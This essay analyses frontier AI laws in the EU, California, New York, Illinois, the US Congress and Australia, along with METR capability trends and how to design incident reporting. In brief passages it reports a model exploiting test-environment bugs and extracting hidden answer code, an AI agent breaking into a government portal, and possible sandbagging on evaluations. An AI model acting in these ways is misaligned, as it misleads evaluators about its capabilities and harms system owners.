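# Why frontier AI may need updated standards and enforcement capacity beyond a single law

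## What a foundational AI law contains and what it leaves open

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. One example is Mythos, which Anthropic released on a restricted basis in April 2026. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. This ability helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. Legislatures have begun to pass laws aimed at the few companies that build these models.

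A foundational AI law sets the basic duties, says who must meet them, names the authorities in charge and provides penalties. It usually contains very little technical detail. It leaves other documents to specify how to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or how securely a company must store its model, and those documents differ greatly in legal force.

### Which documents bind

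Delegated rules are binding rules that an agency or minister writes under a power granted by statute, and can normally amend without a new legislative vote. For instance, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* authorises an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to adopt regulations to implement the law, and to consider additional reporting and publication requirements.

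A technical standard specifies in detail how to test, secure or manage a model. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish standards, and companies adopt them by choice unless a law requires them. The RAISE Act requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its procedures, but it names no standard that the developer must meet.

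In guidance, an authority explains how it interprets the law or what it considers good practice. A company may depart from guidance without breaking the law, though doing so is risky. Guidance can also become binding, as it can under the RAISE Act. The New York office may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if its requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead of the state's reporting rule, and it violates New York law if it later fails to meet the guidance.

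The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Providers that don't sign the code must still comply and show this in some other way.

A safety framework is a developer's own published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The major developers first wrote these voluntarily, but laws in California, New York and Illinois now hold them to the contents. In New York, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, which makes its own commitments enforceable. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. The Act does not require the developer to get anyone's approval for a change, even one that weakens the framework.

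### From a 2023 proposal to the present laws

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, a group from universities, research institutes and AI companies, published an early and influential outline of a regulatory regime for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* names three building blocks: standard-setting to determine what developers should be required to do, registration and reporting to give regulators visibility, and mechanisms to ensure compliance. The compliance mechanisms it discusses include enforcement powers for a supervisory authority and licences for frontier models.

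The European Union legislated first, with its AI Act, enacted in June 2024. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on providers whose models pose what it calls systemic risk. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026. CSIS judges that no American state law is as broad in the models, kinds of risk or harms it covers.

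In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to undergo yearly independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the new law dropped both requirements and focuses on published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports (notices to an authority after a serious safety event) and whistleblower protections.

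New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The amended law resembles California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the act's main novelty as requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

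There is no federal equivalent. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, notes that the Trump administration has largely favoured voluntary, industry-led safeguards. The most relevant proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would put oversight in the Department of Commerce. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites press reports that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the text and might advance it without Obernolte. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

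Australia is at an earlier stage. Its government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory protections and propose a new regulator, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health statistics portal in June. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties, including security controls, independent evaluation of models and rapid notification of incidents. The announcement included no draft legislation, thresholds or start date. In July the government had expected to introduce a bill in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*.

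| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Who supplies the technical detail | Independent audit or evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Code of practice, with European standards to follow | Not compulsory under the Act's text |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer, in its framework | Optional; the developer discloses any use |
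| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The developer; a state office can add reporting rules | Optional; the developer discloses any use |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The developer, in its framework | Yearly compliance audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee, under revision | Commerce Department regulations and licensed verifiers | Yearly compliance audit, plus assessments of adequacy for the largest developers |
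| Australian AI Standards | Announced; no draft law | Undecided | Planned |

Compared with the 2023 proposal, the three state laws mostly make developers' practices more visible. They largely let developers set their own standards, and only Illinois requires an outside check. This partly reflects what could pass. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

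### One duty followed through

The central duty in these laws is for developers to manage severe risks from their models. CSIS compared nine documents, including state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code and voluntary company commitments, and found some form of risk assessment and mitigation in every one.

The American texts are fairly exact about what counts as severe. In the New York State Senate text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

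- given expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out, among other things, information that anyone could find in substantially similar form elsewhere.

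After that, the text is much less detailed. Suppose a company has trained a new model and worries that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The RAISE Act covers a model only if enough computation went into training it, and most of the duties apply only if the company's revenue is also large enough. Both thresholds are indirect measures of danger. A model trained with less computation falls outside the law even if it gives the same help with a pathogen as a covered model. EU rules reduce this problem by letting authorities designate smaller models individually, but someone has to notice the model first.

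The Act requires the company to describe how it sets and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but it does not prescribe a test. The company could give the model a written virology exam, ask specialists to draw a protocol out of it with its refusals switched off, or compare novices who use the model in a laboratory with novices who do not. These methods can give different results, since a model may do very well on the exam and still be of little use in the laboratory. The company must publish summaries of the assessments and their results by the time it releases the model. This lets outsiders criticise the choice of test, but the company may publish on the day of release, when it is late to ask for a different one. The EU's AI Act is a little more specific for models with systemic risk, because it requires evaluation under standardised protocols that reflect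 the state of the art, though someone still has to decide what the state of the art is.

Some of this openness is deliberate. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The FRONTIER bill keeps tests out of the statute by leaving them to private verification organisations, which would apply for a federal licence and propose their own benchmarks and methods. An Under Secretary of Commerce would decide whether these were adequate, and would have to revoke a licence once technical change had made the verifier's methods obsolete. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit, praises the bill for not fixing a single testing method in law. Fathom has an interest in the bill because it developed and promotes this model of verification, but its description is accurate.

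The RAISE Act sets no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. It requires the company to explain how it applies mitigations in light of test results, and how it reviews the adequacy of those mitigations when deciding whether to deploy. This would be the case if, for example, tests showed that the model gives a trained biologist modest help.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The simplest reading of this test is the inequality $B > p \times H$, where $B$ is the expected benefit, $p$ the probability of a catastrophe and $H$ the harm if it happens. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion loss gives an expected loss of $1 million, which the benefits of almost any commercially successful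 model would exceed. For a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion if the probability is one in a hundred, and $10 million if it is one in a hundred thousand. The result therefore depends on a probability that nobody has an established method of estimating. The formula also permits a larger expected loss when the model is more useful. The bill leaves the judgement to the licensed verifiers, under regulations that the Under Secretary has yet to write.

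California and New York do not require an outside auditor. Illinois will from 2028, for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The Illinois audit concerns compliance, and a company can easily comply with an undemanding framework. The FRONTIER bill addresses this by separating the compliance audit from a review of the framework's quality. Large developers would hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own framework. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed verifier, who would report at least every six months on whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough.

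New York's attorney general can seek civil penalties if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. A developer that followed a weak framework, published honest documents and reported incidents on time would have violated none of these provisions, even if its model contributed to a disaster. The New York State Senate text contains no express power to order a model off the market. It also gives injured people no right to sue under the Act, though they keep their remedies under other laws.

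The FRONTIER bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill is less strict in other cases. When a verifier recommends corrections, the developer would have to state in writing what it has done or intends to do about them, but later regulations would determine when a correction becomes compulsory. Even Fathom, which welcomed the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

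## The argument that one law is not enough

The case for going beyond a foundational law rests on three claims:

1. Frontier models change faster than legislatures amend statutes.
2. Good rules depend on technical facts that nobody knows when the legislature votes.
3. Legal duties have little effect unless someone can check whether companies meet them, and can act when they do not.

Advocates often treat these claims as one argument, but they support different measures. If models change faster than statutes, or if legislators lack facts that will emerge later, the regime needs a way to change its rules. Only the claim about checking supports building enforcement capacity, such as hiring inspectors. If every AI company always obeyed the law and reported truthfully, the rules would still go out of date, and someone would have to revise them. If models stopped improving tomorrow, the rules could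 stay as they are, but a regulator would still have to find out whether companies followed them, just as tax authorities audit returns in years when the tax code does not change.

The argument that one law is not enough applies to a statute that sets a few duties and provides no means of revising them or checking compliance. A legislature would not have to pass several statutes to avoid this problem, because a single statute can pay for an agency's staff, authorise penalties and let the agency write rules, within any constitutional limits on delegation. The federal FRONTIER bill would do much of this.

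### Sixty-four months of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a good test of the claim about speed, because legislators had to restructure it before they could pass it. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, recounts that the draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by purpose. A system for medical diagnosis or law enforcement would face strict duties, and one for a harmless purpose would face few. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The model behind it could help diagnose an illness, write a story or produce software, so it belonged in several risk categories. The European Parliament responded with what became Chapter V of the Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose models, however the models are used. The Act became law in June 2024, and the European Commission could enforce those duties from August 2026, 64 months after the first draft.

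To see how much models changed in that time, one needs a measure of pace. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers time skilled people on self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs. In simplified form the curve is

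$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. When $t = h$, the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can handle, not how long it can keep working. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks that take a person two hours several times faster than the person would. Its success rate also varies between those tasks, rather than being 50% on each. In METR's example, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

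*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would double $64/7 \approx 9.1$ times in 64 months. The best models at the end of the period could then complete tasks more than 500 times as long as the best models at the start could, since $2^{64/7} \approx 565$.

The 500-fold multiple is less reliable than the count of nine doublings. When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, it put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or about six and a half months rather than seven. That small change raises the count to almost ten doublings and the multiple to over 900. The ends of METR's original confidence interval, 162 and 223 days, give multiples of about 4,000 and 400.

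METR's recent estimates, made with the new tasks, put the doubling time lower, at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At the 89-day rate, the 26 months between the Act's adoption and its enforcement against model providers would contain almost nine doublings, about as many as the full 64 months would at the old rate. METR fitted this trend to models released up to late 2025, so applying it to later months is an extrapolation.

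There are several reasons to treat the acceleration with caution. Part of it came from changing the test. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) calculated that reasonable alternative curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. It also now labels any value above 16 hours unreliable, because its tasks are too short to test the strongest models properly. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), stands by the long-run slope but says people read far too much into the figure for any single model.

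Models can also cheat on evaluations. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon METR measured depended heavily on how it treated such runs.

METR's newest results, from November 2026, appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities but remained weaker where the work called for judgement. For example, METR asked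 models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Regulators therefore still need people to do much of the work of keeping tests current.

Observers disagree about how fast AI is advancing inside the companies. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better ones.) In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by contrast, the writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that real research work is much messier than benchmark tasks. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew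 far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

Most of this dispute does not undermine the claim about speed. Even if the true doubling time had been 14 months, twice METR's older figure, there would have been between four and five doublings in the 64 months, a 24-fold increase. Naam's evidence matters much more for predictions of superintelligence next year than for the question of whether a five-year legislative process can keep up.

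METR's curve supports the claim that models change quickly, but it cannot show that the danger grew 500-fold while the EU was legislating, because longer tasks do not equal greater risk. The horizon does not measure whether a model would help with a pathogen, how well its refusals hold or who can access it. A model with a modest horizon and no safeguards could be more dangerous than a far stronger one under strict access controls. Capability also varies widely by field, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

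How soon a law becomes outdated depends on what its provisions cover, not on a fixed number of doublings. The 2021 draft failed because one product did not fit its categories, but a duty to report serious incidents could have lasted through the same period with little change. Legislatures also differ in how quickly they update laws. New York amended the RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it. The argument that AI changes faster than the law is therefore strongest for slow legislatures and for provisions that describe the technology itself.

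### What nobody knows at enactment

ChatGPT showed that the Act's drafters had lacked knowledge as much as speed. In 2021 they tried to avoid narrow technical specifications and chose categories they expected to last, but they did not know that the most important systems would have no particular purpose. Schrepel adds that the timing was lucky, because if the Act had already been law when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, its structure would have been fixed before general-purpose models became commercially important.

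Anton Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, thinks the same thing happened again. The legislators added general-purpose models to the Act, with thresholds for training computation and duties to meet before release. Developers then began to improve models greatly by giving them more computation while they answer, and to release them in smaller steps. In his view, the new provisions fitted these changes badly, and the EU had to adjust them further through its code of practice.

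Some of the technical facts a law would need are still missing. A legislator might want a model's safeguards to hold at least 99 times in 100. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon, its own metric, would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. No such test set existed in January 2026. A statute with a 99% threshold would have looked precise, but nobody could have said which models met it.

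Some rules do not depend on those unknown facts. Whistleblower protection works the same way whether a model learns mainly from text or from practice, and roughly the same is true of a duty to publish safety documents. Leicht calls such measures paradigm-independent and supports them, but he doubts that they are enough, because decisions about which systems to cover and what to require of them depend on technical details.

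Scholars have described the underlying difficulty in three ways, which people sometimes treat as interchangeable. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic version, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change its course cheaply but cannot foresee its harms. Once the harms are plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

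The "pacing problem" is that law changes more slowly than technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) extends the problem from legislatures to agencies. Before an American agency can issue a rule, it must carry out several kinds of analysis, take public comments and prepare for lawsuits. Administrative lawyers call the resulting delay ossification. By the time the agency issues a rule, the practice it addresses may have changed. Moving a decision from a legislature to an agency does not by itself make the decision quick, which is a difficulty for advocates of updating standards.

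The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". As Xavier (2026) summarises it in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, governments that act too early may entrench weak or badly aimed measures, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Collingridge's concern was that technology becomes hard to change, whereas the concern here is that rules do. An early mistake therefore does less damage if a regulator can easily correct the rule. A regulator that can get information from developers before harm occurs also does not have to wait as long for evidence.

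Leicht doubts that governments can rely on watching for warning signs. Tracking where companies send their computing power has limits, because the same chips serve many purposes and nobody could have foreseen the move to reasoning models from that data. Waiting for effects on jobs, growth or safety is risky, because a sudden jump in capability may do its damage before the statistics appear. Writing in July 2025, he concluded that nobody knew enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively. He still opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, because the need to act might arise at any time.

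Xavier starts from much the same uncertainty but recommends that governments act on the best evidence they have, state what they do not know and revise their controls at set intervals. He notes that the OECD's scenarios for AI up to 2030 range from a plateau to faster progress, and that the OECD says current evidence cannot rule out any of them. On this view, the case for updating does not depend on METR's trend continuing, because if progress stalls, a regulator with the power to revise its controls can remove unnecessary burdens.

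The disagreement is mostly about whether revision can work in practice. Xavier proposes stricter controls that take effect when a model shows certain capabilities. Leicht objects that such conditions will be either too vague to rely on or so specific that developers can game them, for instance by making a model underperform on the test. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol gives his worry some support, since it shows how much a score can depend on how evaluators treat cheating. But a regulator doesn't have to tie a rule to one score, and a law that can't be revised has the same measurement problem with no way to correct for it.

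### Duties that nobody can check

Outsiders can see whether a company has published a safety framework that the law requires, but not whether it ran the tests the framework describes or left out an alarming result. Companies may still comply with duties that no one checks, because they fear lawsuits, bad publicity or their own employees, so the claim that unchecked duties have "little effect" is too strong as a general statement. It is most plausible where a breach leaves no visible trace and compliance is expensive, as when a bad test result ought to delay a release that competitors are racing to match.

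The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) applies this reasoning to California's SB 53. Its memo calls the law a good first step on transparency but argues that Congress should not copy it as the national standard, because it lacks four things.

SB 53 binds developers to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify that they keep them. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions, and so to reach only fairly egregious cases. It cites the expert report on frontier AI that Governor Newsom commissioned, which concluded from the tobacco industry's history that companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available, so their claims need independent validation.

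ARI's memo argues that SB 53 does not require companies' commitments to be adequate. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. ARI contrasts this with New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature first passed barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, but the amended Act sets no such limit, so the comparison is out of date.

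SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to the law's key definitions every year, and ARI acknowledges that California's legislature, which passes hundreds of substantial bills a year, can probably adopt them. Congress may need years to amend a law even when most members agree on the change. ARI therefore wants a federal agency to have the power to adjust which models and developers a federal law covers, what a framework must contain and which incidents companies must report.

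The fourth gap is emergency response. ARI notes that SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even if the developer finds that a model already in use poses one. The memo calls for federal experts with legal authority to act when a catastrophe is under way or imminent. This goes further than the three claims because, even if the rules were up to date and a regulator could check compliance, emergency power would still be needed for dangers the rules did not anticipate.

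ARI, which campaigns for stronger regulation, bases its argument on the text of SB 53 rather than on any record of how companies have behaved under the law, which took effect only in January 2026. Its memo shows that a developer could evade the law's purpose unnoticed, but not how often developers do so.

METR's work offers some indirect evidence of how hard checking is. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. According to thezvi, when METR investigated at Anthropic, the company redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. In both cases, a capable outside body saw more than the public, which learned only what the developer agreed to release. This does not suggest that the companies lied.

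### The case for general law

Dickinson argues that law already handles new technology well and that new legal machinery tends to make things worse. For example, when passenger elevators spread in the nineteenth century, American courts applied the ordinary rule that people must take reasonable care not to injure others. The rule had worked for haystacks, and it worked for elevators. Legislatures then added detailed requirements, including rules on the strength of ropes. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Unlike the duty of care, much of this detail soon looked outdated or absurd.

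He makes the same argument about AI. If a chatbot falsely reports that a mayor went to prison for bribery, the mayor can sue for defamation. Liability depends on fault and publication, so it does not matter that no human wrote the sentence. When a self-driving car crashes, courts can apply negligence and product liability law.

Opaque systems make fault hard to prove, as Dickinson admits, but courts have faced this problem before. They can impose strict liability, under which the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. They can also presume negligence when the kind of accident rarely happens without it. A federal court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars go forward even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the exact software fault.

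Strict liability is a fairly good response to the claims about speed and missing knowledge. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to use everything it knows about its model, including what no regulator knows. As it learns more, it can improve its precautions without anyone having to amend a rule.

General law is much better suited to harms that are individually bearable and that victims can trace to a source than to the disasters that frontier laws address. A company cannot pay out more than it owns and has insured, so liability gives it no added reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. Compensation also does little for people who have died. And if someone uses a model to make a pathogen, investigators may never establish which model helped.

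Dickinson's second argument is about how special regulators behave in practice. The largest companies have the most to gain from shaping new rules, so they will help write them. Agencies cannot pursue every violation, and their choice of targets may reflect politics or a wish for headlines. Officials may also be too cautious. Everyone blames the U.S. Food and Drug Administration if it approves a harmful drug, but the people who die because it delays a useful one mostly go unnoticed. An AI regulator would be similarly tempted to delay models whose benefits nobody has yet seen.

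Advocates of enforcement capacity have no complete reply to the concern that large companies will write the rules. Narrow powers, published reasons and appeal to the courts can limit the damage, but each also slows the regulator down. Anyone with this concern, however, has little reason to prefer the rival proposal of a law that openly asks large companies to write the rules.

The elevator statutes and the AI Act's history both provide good support for the claim that early rules lock in errors. The claim is strongest as an argument against writing technical detail into a statute. Advocates of updating also oppose this and would put the detail somewhere easier to change. Dickinson's point about ossification shows that an American agency's rulebook may not be easier to change, and whether a better place exists is a question of institutional design.

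A related argument holds that broad duties age well. Dickinson relies here on the legal economist Louis Kaplow, who compared specific rules with open-ended duties. (American lawyers call the latter "standards", which are not the same thing as technical standards.) A specific rule costs more to write, because someone must settle its content in advance. An open-ended duty costs more to apply, because someone must settle its content later, case by case. If $F_r$ and $F_d$ are the costs of writing the rule and the duty, and $c_r$ and $c_d$ the costs of each later decision, the rule is cheaper overall only when the number of decisions $n$ during its useful life satisfies

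$$n > \frac{F_r - F_d}{c_d - c_r}$$

Frontier AI has few developers, and rapid change shortens a rule's useful life, so $n$ is small. This favours open-ended duties.

Schrepel replies that the AI Act's history "refutes" the idea that broad language is enough, because flexible interpretation could not have fitted a general-purpose model into categories defined by purpose. His example is good but proves less than he claims. The 2021 draft attached a broad definition of AI to a fixed list of purposes, and the list failed. A plain duty to take reasonable care would have applied to ChatGPT from the day it was released.

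One of Dickinson's own examples raises another problem for broad drafting. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 against hackers who broke into sensitive systems. The law made it an offence to exceed "authorized access", and in 1996 Congress extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors and employers could then argue that an employee who broke an office computer policy had violated a federal anti-hacking law. The lower courts disagreed for years, and the Supreme Court settled on the narrower reading only in 2021, 25 years after the amendment. Dickinson rightly presents the Act as a warning against technology-specific legislation, but it also shows that vague wording can become a problem as technology changes.

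An open-ended duty also leaves a court or regulator to decide later what reasonable care required of a particular developer, with a particular model, in a particular month. That decision requires evidence from inside the company and people who can understand it. Broad duties thus mean the law needs updating less often, but applying it takes more capacity, so a legislature that chose them to avoid building a regulator would save less than it expected.

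The last objection, which is specific to frontier AI, is that a single law can stay current by holding each developer to its own published framework, as laws such as SB 53 do. A developer's duties then change whenever it revises its methods, without action by a legislature or agency, and the people who know the model best write the details. This is a strong answer to the concern that statutes change slowly and legislators lack expertise. But because companies control the revisions, they can weaken the rules as well as strengthen them. Their revisions also do not change the statute's definition of a covered model. And when a developer adopts a new test, outsiders still cannot tell whether it ran the test properly.

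Dickinson therefore has the better case for defamation, fraud and most accidents, where victims can come forward and courts can compensate them. He also argues persuasively against putting detailed technical rules in statutes. The case for additional standards and enforcement capacity is stronger for severe risks, where the first visible evidence of a breach may be the disaster itself. For those risks, someone needs to be able to look inside the company however fast models improve, and neither broad drafting nor self-updating frameworks remove that need.

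## Deciding what goes in the statute and what can be changed below it

If technical detail in a statute tends to become outdated, drafters have to decide how much of it to move out of the statute. They can put that detail in delegated rules, technical standards or guidance.

Whole topics are too big to sort. Incident reporting, for example, involves separate decisions about whether developers must report, how soon, which events count and what a report looks like. These need not sit in the same document. For each piece, a drafter can ask four questions:

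1. Is this a choice of values? Elected legislators should decide how much risk the public must accept and whom the state may punish, because technical expertise does not settle those questions.
2. Must it bind? If one company's refusal would defeat the purpose, the piece needs a statute or a binding rule. If several methods would serve equally well, guidance or a voluntary standard is enough.
3. How quickly do the underlying facts change?
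4. What would a mistake cost, and who would bear it?

A simple model shows how the last two questions work together. Suppose a provision stays accurate for $T$ months on average, and the responsible body then needs $L$ months to correct it. The share of time for which the provision is wrong is

$$\frac{L}{T+L}$$

As an illustration, if a list of required tests goes out of date after 12 months and a legislature then needs two years to amend it, the list is wrong two-thirds of the time. An agency that needs one year reduces this to half, and an office that can reissue guidance in a month reduces it to about 8%. For a duty that stays sound for twenty years, the figures are about 9% for the legislature and 5% for the agency, so moving it out of the statute gains little. To decide which provisions most need to be quick to change, a drafter would multiply the share of time each is wrong by the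 harm that a month of error does.

The harm from a mistake may also depend on whether it makes a rule too strict or too lax. A drafter could let an agency tighten a security requirement at once but make it follow a full procedure before relaxing one.

### How precise each piece should be

Drafters must also choose between specific rules and open-ended duties, both in the statute and below it. Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules versus Standards* compares the costs of the two approaches, and the result depends on how many decisions a rule will govern. Kaplow counts every time someone has to work out what the law requires, even if the question never reaches a court. If ten developers each released or substantially changed a model once a month, they would face 120 such decisions a year. The small number of frontier developers is therefore a weaker argument for open-ended duties than it first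 appears.

Some parts of a law are also much harder to settle in advance than others. A legislature can write "72 hours" almost as easily as "promptly", and with a fixed number, engineers and lawyers don't have to argue about the deadline during an emergency. A specific rule on how well a model's safeguards must work would require facts that nobody has yet. One law can therefore sensibly combine a precise deadline with a broad duty of adequate protection.

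In *From Principles to Rules*, Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that governments first require developers to follow high-level principles, closely supervise how they do so and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time. The proposal assumes that the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are immature and developers are best placed to improve those practices. Where those assumptions don't hold, a regulator can start with specific rules. Protecting stored model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, draws on decades of ordinary computer security, so it is a better candidate for early rules than testing models for deception.

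This approach needs a capable regulator from the first day. Without one, each developer decides for itself what the principles mean, and the regulator learns nothing that it could later turn into rules. The FRONTIER bill follows part of this approach. Its test that benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk is a principle, but the U.S. House of Representatives text also gives the Under Secretary of Commerce only 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so the first version will have to rest largely on what companies already do. The Under Secretary must then review the requirements at least once a year, so later versions can draw on experience.

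### Incident reporting, piece by piece

The FRONTIER bill puts nearly all of its incident-reporting scheme in the statute, but applying the four questions leads to a different placement for some parts.

| Piece | Where the four questions put it | Where the FRONTIER bill puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Statute | Statute |
| Deadline | Statute, with a power to shorten it by rule | Statute |
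| Reportable events | Core events in the statute, others by delegated rule | Statute, as a closed list |
| Contents and form | Technical standard for the data format, guidance for examples | Basic contents in the statute, the rest by regulation |

The duty itself belongs in the statute. It forces companies to hand over damaging information about themselves or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, and the reasons for it will hold regardless of what models can do.

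Whether to fix the reporting deadline in the statute is a closer call. The bill gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe one has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. A failed Utah bill would have allowed 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). No technical fact makes either number right. A shorter deadline helps authorities warn other potential victims but gives the company less time to find out what happened. The FRONTIER bill eases this conflict by letting developers amend a report after filing it. A legislature can reasonably set the deadline itself and give the agency limited power to shorten it if incidents begin to spread faster.

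The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and leaves the exact deadlines to a code of practice. These range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms. Officials can revise the code more easily than the Act, but a provider that has not signed the code is bound only by the Act's vaguer wording.

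The list of events is most likely to go out of date. The FRONTIER bill names four:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model;
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

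The bill does not define "loss of control" and gives the Under Secretary no express power to add reportable events. If an AI agent breaks into someone else's computer system, as OpenAI's did in Australia, the developer must report it only if the break-in counts as loss of control or causes harm on a catastrophic scale. Boston 25 News reported that Australia's government wants its own scheme to cover "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER bill, was already revising it four months after its introduction. Her revision would also expand incident reporting, according to press reports that Lau and colleagues cite. A safer design would name the core events in the statute and let the agency add others of similar seriousness by rule.

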